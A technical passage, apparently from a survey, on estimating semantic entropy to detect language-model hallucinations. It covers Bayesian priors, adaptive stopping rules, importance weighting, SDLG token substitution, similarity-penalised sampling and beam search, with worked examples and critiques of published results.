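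This treatment avoids the main fault of the probability-weighted estimate, because an unseen paraphrase can only add to a meaning's probability. If a single sampled string has probability 0.95 and the answers have two possible meanings, the entropy can be at most 0.20 nats. If the string is a long sentence with probability one in a million, the limit has almost no effect. The limits must be computed from raw probabilities that include the end token, which the researchers found was left out in the code of the 2024 semantic entropy paper.

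### How many samples the method saves

The algorithm also uses the posterior variance to decide when to stop sampling, drawing answers one at a time until the variance falls below a chosen value $\gamma$. (The inequality is printed backwards, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) Questions with varied answers therefore receive more samples than questions with consistent ones.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* reports tests with two Llama models and one Mistral model on four question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. For each model and question set, the researchers generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions. They used 200 questions to learn the prior on $K$ and 800 for testing. Generating the answers took over a week on one GPU, while estimating the entropies took about 12 minutes on a CPU.

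The table shows AUROC averaged over the twelve combinations, with the same number of answers for every question.

| Answers per question | Count-based | Probability-weighted, length-normalised | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Most of the Bayesian score's advantage is at one or two answers. With a single answer, the other two estimates are always zero, so they can't rank questions, while the Bayesian score can still use that answer's probability. A fairer comparison for a single answer is the log-probability of a separate low-temperature answer. The Bayesian score did better than this on all eight Llama combinations but worse on three of the four Mistral combinations. With ten answers, the Bayesian score was ahead of the length-normalised one on some combinations, such as 0.796 against 0.779 for Mistral on Natural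 Questions, and level on others.

When the number of answers could vary between questions, the method needed 59% as many samples as the standard one to reach the same AUROC. The abstract of the journal version gives 53%. Both figures combine the effects of the learned prior, the string probabilities and the variable sample size, so an analyst who adopts only the stopping rule should not expect the same reduction in samples.

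These results are also weak evidence about the accuracy of the entropy itself. The researchers tried $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on one model and question set and found that performance hardly changed. Under a fixed $K$, the same change in $\alpha$ can move an estimate by 1.5 nats, as the first table shows. Both can be true because changing the prior can shift all the scores without changing their ranking.

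### Adding guided exploration

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, combine a similar Bayesian estimate with a search for new meanings. After sampling a few answers in the usual way, their method picks a token that matters to an answer's meaning, replaces it with a likely alternative and has the model continue from there. These later answers come from a proposal distribution, so they need importance weights. As before, sampling stops once the posterior variance is small enough.

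Sun and colleagues use a Poisson prior on the number of meanings. Its mean is the perplexity of the first few answers, weighted towards the tokens that carry the meaning. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so a perplexity of 2 sets the expected number of meanings at about two. This prior doesn't have to be learned from training questions, but it can fail when the model is nearly certain of each token, because the perplexity is then close to 1 and the calculation includes at most about three meanings unless more have already appeared.

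Sun and colleagues also use the counts to update the weights on $K$, which the Spotify method does not do. Their printed formula gives the probability of the counts for particular meanings, but leaves out the number of ways to choose which of the $K$ meanings appeared. For example, under a flat prior and ignoring string probabilities, two answers differ in meaning with probability $(K-1)/(K+1)$, which rises with $K$. The printed formula gives $2/(K(K+1))$, which falls with $K$, so disagreement would count as evidence for fewer meanings. Code based on the formula should include the missing factor, $K!/(K-k)!$ when $k$ meanings have appeared.

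On four question-answering datasets, Sun and colleagues report that their method needs about 50% fewer samples than existing methods for comparable detection when few samples are available, and that it raises AUROC by an average of 12.6% with the same number of samples. Like the Spotify savings, these figures measure detection, not the error of the entropy estimate.

### A stopping rule that needs only the counts

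An analyst without training questions or log-probabilities can still decide adaptively when to stop sampling, provided the prior doesn't confine the entropy to a narrow range. One workable prior mixes flat Dirichlet priors over $K$ meanings, for $K$ from 1 to 50, with weights proportional to $1/K$. Under a flat prior the expected entropy is $H_K - 1$, which rises by $1/K$ when the $K$th meaning is added, so these weights spread the prior roughly evenly over entropy. The NSB mixture has the same aim.

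After $n$ answers with $k$ meanings, the weight on each $K \ge k$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{K!}{(K-k)!}\cdot\frac{(K-1)!}{(K+n-1)!}.$$

The analyst computes the posterior mean and variance for each $K$ and combines them as in the Spotify method. Sampling stops when the standard deviation falls below a target, here 0.3 nats, or when the sample reaches a fixed maximum, such as 20 answers.

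Suppose every sampled answer to one question has the same meaning, while answers to a second question can have any of the six meanings in the worked example. The second question's meanings arrive in the order A, B, A, A, C, A, B, A, D, A, A, B.

| Question | Counts so far | Estimate (nats) | Standard deviation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 4 | 0.15 | 0.33 | Continue |
| Consistent | 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Stop |
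| Six meanings | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.50 | 0.36 | Continue |
| Six meanings | 7, 3, 1, 1 | 1.39 | 0.29 | Stop |

The first question takes five answers and the second takes twelve. If four-fifths of an analyst's questions were like the first and the rest were like the second, the average would be 6.4 answers per question. For the second question, the plain count gives an entropy of 1.08 nats when sampling stops, while the true value is 1.43.

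The same rule fails with a fixed prior. With $\alpha = 1$ and either 6 or 50 assumed meanings, the standard deviation is below 0.3 before the model has produced any answers, so sampling would stop immediately and the estimate would come entirely from the prior. Checking the standard deviation at $n = 0$ before using a stopping rule would catch this problem.

### When early answers happen to agree

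A rule like this stops soonest when the first few answers agree, which can happen by chance. If the answers to a question have two possible meanings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the first five answers all agree 59% of the time. The estimate is then 0.10 nats, below the true value of 0.33, but the reported standard deviation is 0.25, so the true value is still within one standard deviation of the estimate. The count-based estimate for the same answers would be zero, with no measure of its uncertainty.

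A minimum sample size makes complete agreement unlikely on questions whose answers vary widely. For the six-meaning question, the first two answers agree 32% of the time, the first three 14% and the first five only 3%. A minimum is much less effective when one meaning dominates. With two meanings at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, even ten answers have a 35% chance of all agreeing, and reducing that to 5% would take 29 answers. Setting the minimum that high would remove most of the adaptive rule's savings.

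String probabilities don't remove the problem either. If the only sampled wording of the common meaning has probability 0.9, the meaning has a probability of at least 0.9. That rules out high entropy but not zero entropy, since unseen paraphrases could account for the other 0.1.

The prior determines how much confidence five matching answers should produce. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the analyst planned five answers or stopped at five because they agreed. Stopping early is therefore not an error in itself, but the quality of the result depends on how well the prior fits the questions. A prior learned from trivia questions may produce too much confidence on medical ones.

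The analyst can test this match by drawing one extra answer for 200 of the questions where sampling stopped after five matching answers. Under the $1/K$ prior, the next answer after $n$ matching ones has a new meaning with probability of about $1/n^2$, or 4% after five, so about eight of the 200 extra answers should have a new meaning. If twenty do, the prior understates the chance of a new meaning for these questions, and the analyst should raise the minimum sample or put more weight on larger values of $K$. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* reports no such check, so its AUROC results don't show how often its early stops missed a second meaning.

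## Importance sampling and generation steered towards different meanings

A stopping rule decides how many answers to draw, but rare meanings still turn up only by chance. If a meaning has probability 0.05, its share of ten answers has a standard deviation of 0.069, which is larger than the probability. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the probability takes 1,900 answers. Importance sampling instead draws answers from a proposal distribution that produces rare meanings more often, then weights the answers to correct for the changed probabilities.

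### The weighted estimate

Let $p(s)$ be the model's probability for a string and $q(s)$ its probability under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $q(s)$ turns the probability of a class into an average over the proposal:

$$p(c) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s) = \sum_{s \in c} q(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

The average over $n$ answers drawn from $q$ therefore estimates it:

$$\hat p(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\, s_i \in c} w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}.$$

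If the proposal is the model's own distribution, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the plain count.

The estimate is right on average if $q(s)$ is above zero for every string in the class that the model can produce, because weighting can't correct for strings that are never sampled. Entropy depends on all the classes, so the proposal must be able to produce every string that the model can. For example, a proposal that chooses only from the 50 most likely tokens fails this condition if the measured distribution has no such limit.

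### Why uneven weights are a problem

The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}[\hat p(c)] = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{s \in c}\frac{p(s)^2}{q(s)} - p(c)^2\Big].$$

A string that is likely under the model but unlikely under the proposal adds a large term to the sum. It rarely appears in the sample, and when it does, its weight is large enough to dominate the estimate.

Suppose a proposal for the six-meaning question in the worked example draws meaning E half the time and the other five meanings in their usual proportions. Answers with meaning E then have a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and all others have a weight of 1.9. With ten answers, the standard deviation of E's estimated probability falls from 0.069 to 0.016, but that of A's rises from 0.16 to 0.26. A proposal that gives a precise estimate of one meaning's probability can therefore give a poor estimate of the entropy.

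Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, shows that a plausible proposal can fail badly. He estimates the chance that a software project with ten tasks takes more than 70 days, using a proposal that makes every task four times as long on average. In 10,000 simulated projects, one had 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked far better. With 200,000 simulations, it cut the variance by a factor of about 1,200 compared with ordinary sampling.

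Text has a similar difficulty, because the weight of an answer is the product of one factor per token. Suppose the factors are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The average squared weight is then 1.09 for one token and $1.09^{20}$, or about 5.6, for twenty. A method that changes the probabilities of every token can therefore produce very uneven weights, even if each change is mild. Changing a single token limits this unevenness.

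A defensive mixture limits the weights by drawing some of the answers from the model. If half the answers come from the model and half from another distribution $r$, then $q = (p + r)/2$ and no weight can exceed 2. The mixture can also produce every string that the model can. However, the analyst needs $r(s)$ for every answer, including those drawn from the model, to compute the weights.

### Dividing by the total weight

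The estimated class probabilities above need not sum to one. The self-normalised form makes them do so:

$$\tilde p(c) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i \in c} w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) notes that this form can still be used when the target probabilities are known only up to a constant factor. Its validity condition is stricter, though, because the denominator depends on every string. The proposal must therefore give every string a nonzero probability, even if we only want to estimate the probability of a single class.

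Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, point out that self-normalising can reduce an estimate's variance but introduces bias. Their method resamples the same weighted draws to remove much of this bias without raising the variance. Applied to semantic entropy, it would improve the estimated class probabilities but would not remove the bias from the entropy formula itself.

The usual diagnostic for uneven weights is the effective sample size, which is meant to give the number of ordinary draws that would be equally informative. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) defines it through the ratio of the two estimators' variances. In practice analysts use an approximation that depends only on the weights:

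$$n_e = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is 10 for ten equally weighted answers and approaches 1 as one answer takes nearly all the weight. Its derivation treats the weights as fixed and unrelated to the quantity being averaged. Owen questions that assumption because the weights and the quantity depend on the same draws.

### What happens to the entropy

Even unbiased class probabilities give a biased entropy, because Jensen's inequality applies to importance-weighted estimates as it does to counts.

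The question with two meanings, at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, allows an exact comparison. Suppose each meaning has one wording and the proposal draws each wording half the time, so the weights are 1.8 and 0.2. Owen shows that, for large samples, the best proposal for a self-normalised estimate of one class's probability draws that class half the time, so this is about the most favourable case possible. The true entropy is 0.33 nats, and the table gives the results for ten answers.

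| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, counted | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Even proposal, not normalised | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Even proposal, self-normalised | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Without normalisation, the estimated class probabilities are correct on average, but the entropy estimate is as biased as the count-based estimate and varies more. It is negative in 17% of samples, because the estimated probabilities can add up to more than one. For the six-meaning question, a proposal that draws all six meanings with equal probability gives a bias of −0.30 nats without normalisation, slightly worse than the count-based estimate's −0.28.

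The self-normalised estimate does much better here. It gives the rare meaning an average probability of 0.118 instead of 0.1, and this error happens to offset the downward bias of the entropy formula. Its typical error matches that of an estimate from 25 to 30 ordinary answers, even though its effective sample size of only about 6 would suggest that the steered sample is worse than ten ordinary answers. An analyst can use a low effective sample size to detect that a few answers dominate the estimate, but not to judge whether a proposal has improved the entropy estimate.

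Designing this proposal required knowing both meanings and their probabilities beforehand. With a real question, the method has to find the alternatives itself.

### How SDLG searches for another meaning

Aichberger and colleagues developed Semantically Diverse Language Generation (SDLG) to find answers with different meanings. Ordinary sampling may repeat the same answer many times, whereas SDLG starts from one answer and changes the word most likely to alter its meaning. In their example, "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" keeps the meaning, while replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes it.

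The model first produces an answer in the usual way. SDLG then gives this answer to an entailment model as both sentences of a pair, and the entailment model predicts that the answer entails itself. SDLG computes a loss $L$ that measures how far this prediction is from "contradiction". It then computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. The gradient indicates which small changes to the embeddings would push the prediction towards contradiction.

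SDLG uses three scores to choose a substitution. In the formulas below, $z_i$ is the embedding of the answer's $i$th token, $z_j$ is the embedding of a possible replacement $v_j$, and $\nabla_i L$ is the gradient for the $i$th token.

| Score | Formula | What a high value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | $A_i = \lVert z_i \odot \nabla_i L\rVert$ | Changing this token would strongly affect the meaning |
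| Substitution | $S_{ij} = \cos(z_i - z_j,\ \nabla_i L)$ | This replacement moves the embedding towards contradiction |
| Importance | $I_{ij} = p(v_j \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}, x)$ | The model finds this replacement likely at this point |

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists element by element. The substitution score uses $z_i - z_j$ because lowering the loss means moving against its gradient.

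Aichberger and colleagues rank the pairs of token and replacement by the average of their three scores. They consider only tokens that begin a word and ignore replacements with a probability below 0.001. The attribution score has no fixed upper limit, while the other two can't exceed 1, so anyone reimplementing the method should check how the code scales the scores before averaging them.

To produce the second answer, SDLG takes the highest-ranked pair, keeps the first answer up to that pair's position and inserts its replacement. The language model then generates the rest as usual. The third answer uses the next pair in the ranking, and so on. SDLG makes every substitution in the first answer, so two substitutions may still lead to the same new meaning.

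Forcing a token does not guarantee an answer with a different meaning. When asked who proposed the theory of relativity, a model may first answer "Albert Einstein did." If SDLG then forces "Schweitzer" after "Albert", a model that is uncertain of the answer may go on to credit Albert Schweitzer, while a confident model may write "Albert Schweitzer didn't, but Albert Einstein did", which means the same as the first answer. Aichberger and colleagues compare the procedure to a stress test.

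SDLG needs access to the probabilities of many alternative tokens and a way to have the model continue a partial answer, so an interface that returns only finished text is not enough. The entailment model and the language model must also have matching vocabularies, as DeBERTa and the tested models do, or a learned mapping between their embeddings.

### The weight of a forced answer

Forcing an unlikely token makes the resulting answer far more common than it would be under ordinary sampling. Suppose SDLG inserts token $v$ at position $t$. Write $a$ for the tokens before it and $b$ for the regenerated remainder. The model's probability for the whole answer is

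$$p(s) = p(a)\;p(v \mid a)\;p(b \mid a, v).$$

Under SDLG, the first answer begins with $a$ with probability $p(a)$. The method then inserts $v$ with certainty, and the model generates $b$ with its usual probability:

$$q(s) = p(a)\cdot 1 \cdot p(b \mid a, v), \qquad w = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)} = p(v \mid a).$$

Everything cancels except the model's probability for the forced token. The weight therefore doesn't depend on the answer's length, which avoids the accumulation of factors described earlier.

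Suppose the first answer credits Einstein, and the answer with the forced "Schweitzer" credits Schweitzer. The first answer has weight 1 because no word in it was forced. If the model gives "Schweitzer" a probability of 0.08 at that point, the forced answer has weight 0.08. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.08 gives shares of 0.926 and 0.074, and an entropy of 0.26 nats. Counting the two answers equally would give 0.69 nats, which would be correct only if the model gave both names the same probability.

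If the choice of name depends only on this token and Einstein has the remaining probability of 0.92, the true entropy is 0.28 nats, and the estimate from the two answers is within 0.02 nats of it. With ten ordinary samples, there is a 43% chance that every answer credits Einstein, in which case the entropy estimated from the counts would be zero.

### Whether the weight is correct

The derivation assumes that SDLG would replace the token at position $t$ for any first answer beginning with $a$. But SDLG chooses which token to replace using a gradient that depends on the whole answer, so it might have chosen another token if the words after position $t$ had been different. Aichberger and colleagues call the assumption strong and leave it for future work.

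If only half of the first answers that begin with "Albert" led to the "Schweitzer" substitution, SDLG would produce the forced answer half as often. Its weight would be 0.16 instead of 0.08, and the entropy would be 0.40 nats instead of 0.26. SDLG might also reach the same final answer from a different first answer by substituting at another position, which would raise $q(s)$ and lower the weight. An exact weight would have to account for every way SDLG can produce the answer.

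The deterministic choice causes a more basic problem. For each token that SDLG might insert after $a$, the sum of $q(s)$ over all remainders is $p(a)$. The total over all strings is therefore 1 only if there is exactly one such token for each $a$. But then the proposal can't produce an answer with any other token at that position, so it fails the validity condition.

The failure is visible in the weights. Under a valid proposal, they average 1, because $\sum_s q(s)\,p(s)/q(s) = \sum_s p(s) = 1$. A forced answer's weight is a probability, so it is at most 1 and usually much lower. If all forced answers have the token "Schweitzer", their average weight is 0.08, because they cover only the 8% of continuations that begin with that name.

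SDLG keeps the first answer, which covers some of what the forced answers can't reach, but gives it a weight of 1, which is too large. Suppose a model's one-word answers are five different names with probabilities 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. SDLG starts with the most likely name and forces the other four. Their weights are 1, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, which give the first name a share of 0.59 instead of 0.30. The estimated entropy is 1.23 nats, below the true value of 1.54, even though the sample contains every possible answer.

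The first answer in the experiments also came from beam search, which does not sample in proportion to probability. This means $q(s)$ no longer includes the factor $p(a)$, so that factor doesn't cancel. If SDLG forces a token with probability 0.08 after an opening with probability 0.5 under the model, the answers that begin with that opening and token have a total probability of 0.04.

### Treating the forced tokens as branches

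An analyst can avoid these assumptions by treating the first answer as fixed. Each forced token $v$ then defines a branch, the set of all answers that begin with $a$ followed by $v$. Its probability is exactly $p(a)\,p(v \mid a)$. Branches from the same first answer don't overlap, because each one diverges from that answer at a different position or with a different token.

Let $B$ be the total probability of the branches that SDLG explores. The probability of a class is

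$$p(c) = \sum_{\text{branches}} p(\text{branch})\;p(c \mid \text{branch}) + (1-B)\;p(c \mid \text{no branch}).$$

The regenerated remainder is a fair draw from its branch, so it gives an unbiased but crude estimate of $p(c \mid \text{branch})$. For the last term, the analyst draws some ordinary answers from the model and discards those that fall into an explored branch. The rest are fair draws from everything else the model can generate. Survey statisticians call this stratified sampling, and it works however SDLG chose the tokens, provided the choice didn't depend on the ordinary answers.

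In the example with five names, the four branches have a total probability of 0.70. Every ordinary answer outside them is the first name, so that name gets the remaining 0.30, and the entropy is exactly 1.54 nats. In the Einstein example, if every answer begins with "Albert", five ordinary answers that credit Einstein and one forced answer that credits Schweitzer give an entropy of 0.28 nats.

Sampling only one continuation from a high-probability branch is unreliable, because it assigns all of the branch's probability to one meaning. Sampling several would show whether the forced name persists or the model usually returns to its original answer. The entropy estimate would still be biased downward. Aichberger and colleagues did not test this combination, so no evidence from real models supports it.

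### The score used in the experiments

The published experiments do not test the simple weights either. In their appendix, Aichberger and colleagues write that they weighted each answer by its string probability "in addition to" the importance weights. A string's probability already includes the probability of the forced token, so if the code multiplies the string probability by the importance weight, it counts that token's probability twice.

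For the Einstein example, assume the two answers differ in probability only through the name. Using both factors gives them weights of 0.92 and $0.08 \times 0.08 = 0.0064$. The entropy is then 0.04 nats, far below the true value of 0.28.

Their score also takes the logarithm of unnormalised class totals, which adds the term $-\log Z$ explained earlier. When the forced answers have very small weights, $Z$ is close to the first answer's probability, so much of the score may reflect that probability. The results below are therefore weak evidence of how accurately SDLG estimates semantic entropy.

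### Results against ordinary sampling

Aichberger and colleagues compared the two sampling methods on the same OPT models and question sets that were used to test the entropy formulas, again with ten answers per question. They used about 800 questions from TruthfulQA and about 8,000 each from CoQA and TriviaQA. They tuned the temperature of ordinary sampling on each question set, trying five values between 0.25 and 2, whereas SDLG needed no such tuning.

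The table gives the AUROC for ordinary sampling and then for SDLG. Both use the class-weighted formula, so the flaw in the original estimator doesn't affect the comparison.

| OPT model | TruthfulQA | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | 0.846 → 0.920 | 0.744 → 0.744 | 0.804 → 0.809 |
| 6.7B | 0.781 → 0.881 | 0.764 → 0.759 | 0.822 → 0.829 |
| 13B | 0.896 → 0.956 | 0.758 → 0.760 | 0.838 → 0.845 |
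| 30B | 0.864 → 0.927 | 0.767 → 0.768 | 0.831 → 0.840 |

SDLG scores higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, ties in one and does slightly worse in one. Its gains on TruthfulQA are between 0.06 and 0.10, but the fuller table in the appendix lists somewhat higher values for ordinary sampling on that set, which would reduce the gains to roughly 0.05 to 0.07. TruthfulQA is also the smallest of the three sets, and these scores depend on the unusual grading rule described earlier.

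On TriviaQA, SDLG improves AUROC in all four comparisons, by at most 0.009, so it probably does help a little. On CoQA, the differences range from −0.005 to 0.002, which is effectively a tie. If half the answers are wrong, a single AUROC on 8,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.005, although comparing methods on the same questions makes the estimated difference between them more precise.

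The pattern may come from answer length. TruthfulQA answers are whole sentences, so many ordinary draws can be rewordings of the same sentence. TriviaQA answers are short, so ten ordinary draws may include most of the likely alternatives. But the question sets also differ in subject, prompting and grading, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

### More meanings without better detection

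On CoQA, SDLG found 19% more meaning classes than ordinary sampling after two answers and 74% more after ten. Ordinary sampling was run at the temperature at which it best detected wrong answers. If that temperature was low, ordinary sampling would have produced fewer rare meanings, which would have made the difference larger.

The extra classes hardly changed the AUROC on the same question set. This may be because most of them have low probability, so correct weights give them little influence on the entropy estimate. Finding a meaning with probability 0.001 adds one class to the count but only about 0.008 nats to the entropy.

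Some of the extra classes may also be errors by the entailment model. SDLG uses DeBERTa to choose substitutions that look like contradictions, then uses it again to decide whether the resulting answers differ in meaning. Any wording that DeBERTa wrongly treats as a contradiction is therefore more likely to enter the sample and to count as a new class. Checking the added classes with a different model or by hand would show how many are real.

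### Computation and independent evidence

SDLG reuses the part of the first answer before each substitution, so the language model has fewer tokens to generate. Aichberger and colleagues report that SDLG reduces arithmetic operations by an average of at least 15% on TruthfulQA, 33% on CoQA and 21% on TriviaQA. SDLG adds a forward and a backward pass through the entailment model, but these take less computation than generating one token with a language model of several billion parameters. The reduction is greater for longer answers and larger models.

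They also report that a single answer generated with SDLG usually works better than up to ten answers from other methods. If that holds for other models, generating fewer answers would save much more computation than reusing the openings of answers.

The detailed figures here come from the 2024 preprint, whose tests cover only the OPT models. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the ICLR conference, repeats the claim that SDLG consistently outperforms existing methods, but the preprint's CoQA results do not support "consistently".

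Other groups have adopted parts of the idea. Sun and colleagues combine token substitution with a Bayesian estimate (see the previous section). *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (2025) also steers generation with an entailment model and corrects the result with importance weights, but it penalizes partial answers as they are generated. Both methods change the sampler, so their results do not replicate SDLG's. A direct replication would run SDLG on current instruction-tuned models, use a separate judge to group the answers, and compare the estimated entropy with an estimate from a large ordinary sample.

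## Other ways to diversify the samples

SDLG finishes one answer and then forces a different token into it. Other methods change the token probabilities while the model is still writing, search for likely strings, forbid repeats or change the prompt. Any of them can produce meanings that would not appear in ten ordinary answers. They differ mainly in whether the analyst can still tell how probable those meanings are under the original model and prompt.

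### Penalising similarity during generation

*Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, by Ji Won Park and Kyunghyun Cho, makes a token less likely if it would make the new answer resemble an earlier one. Let $S$ be the set of earlier answers and $a$ the text written so far. The method draws the next token $v$ from

$$q(v \mid a) \propto p(v \mid a)\,\exp\big(-\lambda \max_{s \in S} E(av, s)\big).$$

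Here $E$ is the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an earlier answer credits Einstein. The model has now written "Albert" and gives "Einstein" probability 0.92 and "Schweitzer" 0.08. If the two continuations have similarity scores of 0.9 and 0.1, a $\lambda$ of 3 changes the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49.

The entailment model has to judge unfinished text, which it was not trained to do. Park and Cho add a marker for cut-off sentences to DeBERTa and retrain about 0.3% of its parameters on sentence pairs in which one sentence stops early. The retrained model classifies 73.3% of pairs correctly on a test set that includes every cut-off point. On whole sentences it scores 91.0%, about the same as before. Given only one token of a sentence, it typically assigns entailment a probability of one third, which is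 equivalent to guessing among three options. This could be a problem for short answers, because the first token or two may settle the meaning before the entailment model has enough text to judge it.

The method adjusts $\lambda$ during generation. By default, $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises whenever the similarity score exceeds 0.3. In the runs that Park and Cho plot, $\lambda$ reaches only about 0.15 over roughly 30 tokens. At that value, the probability of "Schweitzer" would rise from 0.08 to 0.09.

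### Weights and control variates

A steered answer's importance weight is the product of $p(v \mid a)/q(v \mid a)$ over its tokens. The penalty never reduces a probability to zero, so every string remains possible and the proposal meets the validity condition, which SDLG's proposal does not. Code that samples only from the few most likely tokens would no longer meet this condition.

The proposal changes each time an answer joins $S$, so the analyst has to record the probabilities used to draw each answer. With weights based on those probabilities, the estimates of the unnormalised class probabilities are right on average. Each token changes an answer's weight by a factor of at most $e^{\lambda}$, so for twenty tokens with $\lambda$ at 0.15, the weight lies between about 1/20 and 20. Park and Cho report an effective sample size above 0.4 times the number of answers, or more than six out of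 16.

They also try to reduce the variance with a control variate, a correction term with a known average. Suppose we want the average of $h$, and a second quantity $g$ has the known average $\mu_g$. If $g$ comes out too high in a sample and the two tend to rise together, $h$ is probably too high as well, so we adjust it:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_i - \alpha\,(g_i - \mu_g)\big].$$

For a fixed $\alpha$, the correction averages to zero over many samples, so it adds no bias. The $\alpha$ that minimizes the variance is the covariance of $h$ and $g$ divided by the variance of $g$. This choice multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $h$ and $g$, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance.

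As printed, though, the correction in Park and Cho's formula for semantic entropy is zero for any $\alpha$. Their $g$ is $-\log p(s)$, whose true average is the entropy over strings, which is unknown. The formula replaces it with the weighted average from the same sample, and weighted deviations from their own average always sum to zero. Their appendix correctly states that the average must be known in closed form.

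The importance weights would meet this requirement, because their expected value is 1 under a valid proposal. For the question whose two meanings have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a proposal could draw each meaning half the time. If four of ten answers have the rare meaning, its unnormalised estimate is 0.08 and the average weight is 1.16. The best $\alpha$ is −0.125, which corrects the estimate to 0.08 + 0.125 × 0.16 = 0.10, the true probability. The correction is exact because each meaning has only one wording. With real answers, the correlation would be weaker and the improvement smaller.

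### How well steering works

Park and Cho compared samplers by the AUROC of semantic entropy, using 16 answers per question. The table shows their results for two of the models. AmbigQA is a set of ambiguous questions, many with several valid answers.

| Model | Question set | Ordinary sampling, temperature 1 | Diverse beam search | SDLG | Steered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | CoQA | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
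| OPT-13B | TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| OPT-13B | AmbigQA | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| OPT-13B | TruthfulQA | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | CoQA | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Steering had the highest AUROC in nine of the 15 combinations of model and question set, tied for the highest in three, and was 0.01 behind in the other three. It beat ordinary sampling at temperature 1 in every combination, by 0.08 on average. Most of the individual results have a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.06, so the consistency of the gains is stronger evidence than any single gain. The comparison with SDLG is less reliable, because Park and Cho wrote their own simplified version of it to cope with mismatched vocabularies,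 and they suspect that the simplification weakened it.

They also write that the advantage is clearer on CoQA and AmbigQA than on TriviaQA, where answers are short. But in their table, the average gain over ordinary sampling is larger on TriviaQA (0.10) than on the other two (0.08 each).

One of their examples shows why the weights matter. When asked for a way to measure the Hubble constant, Llama 3 gave eight ordinary answers with two meanings. Two used Cepheid variable stars and six used supernovae. Eight steered answers had seven meanings. One of the new meanings was a real method, based on the cosmic microwave background, but Park and Cho label four others nonsensical, including "The expansion". If the answers were weighted equally, the entropy would be 1.91 nats for the steered set and 0.56 for the ordinary set, mostly because of the nonsensical answers. The paper does not give the weights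 for these answers.

Steering also takes much more computation than grouping the finished answers. Suppose the method checks the ten likeliest tokens at each step for 16 answers of 20 tokens each. Comparing each candidate token with all earlier answers in both directions takes 48,000 runs of the entailment model, while grouping the finished answers takes at most 240. The method must also generate the answers one after another, because each depends on those before it.

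### Beam search

Beam search produces distinct answers without a similarity penalty. At each step it extends its partial answers and keeps the $M$ most probable results. It ends with $M$ different high-probability strings, which are the same on every run.

*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) uses these strings in place of random samples, because ordinary sampling wastes effort on repeats. With Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, 30% to 50% of ten sampled answers repeated an earlier one when the answer was two to four tokens long, compared with about 17% at eight tokens or more.

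They weight each string by its share of the total probability of all $M$ strings. This weighting gives the sum over distinct strings described earlier, so it has the same weakness when a meaning has many wordings. More sampling can't reveal the error, because the search leaves out the same strings every time.

Fadeeva and colleagues prove when the exchange pays off for a simpler score called dissimilarity. This is the average of $1 - s$ over the model's possible answers, where $s$ is the similarity between an answer and the one given to the user. The beam estimate has no random error, but it ignores everything outside the beams. If the beams hold total probability $m$, its error is $1-m$ times the difference in average dissimilarity between the strings inside and outside the beams. An ordinary sample has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is at most 0.5. In the worst case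 that difference is 1, which with $\sigma$ at 0.5 gives the condition

$$m > 1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}.$$

For ten beams, the threshold is 0.842, and only 22.7% of 2,000 TriviaQA questions met it. However, the worst case is rare, and beams can do better even below the threshold.

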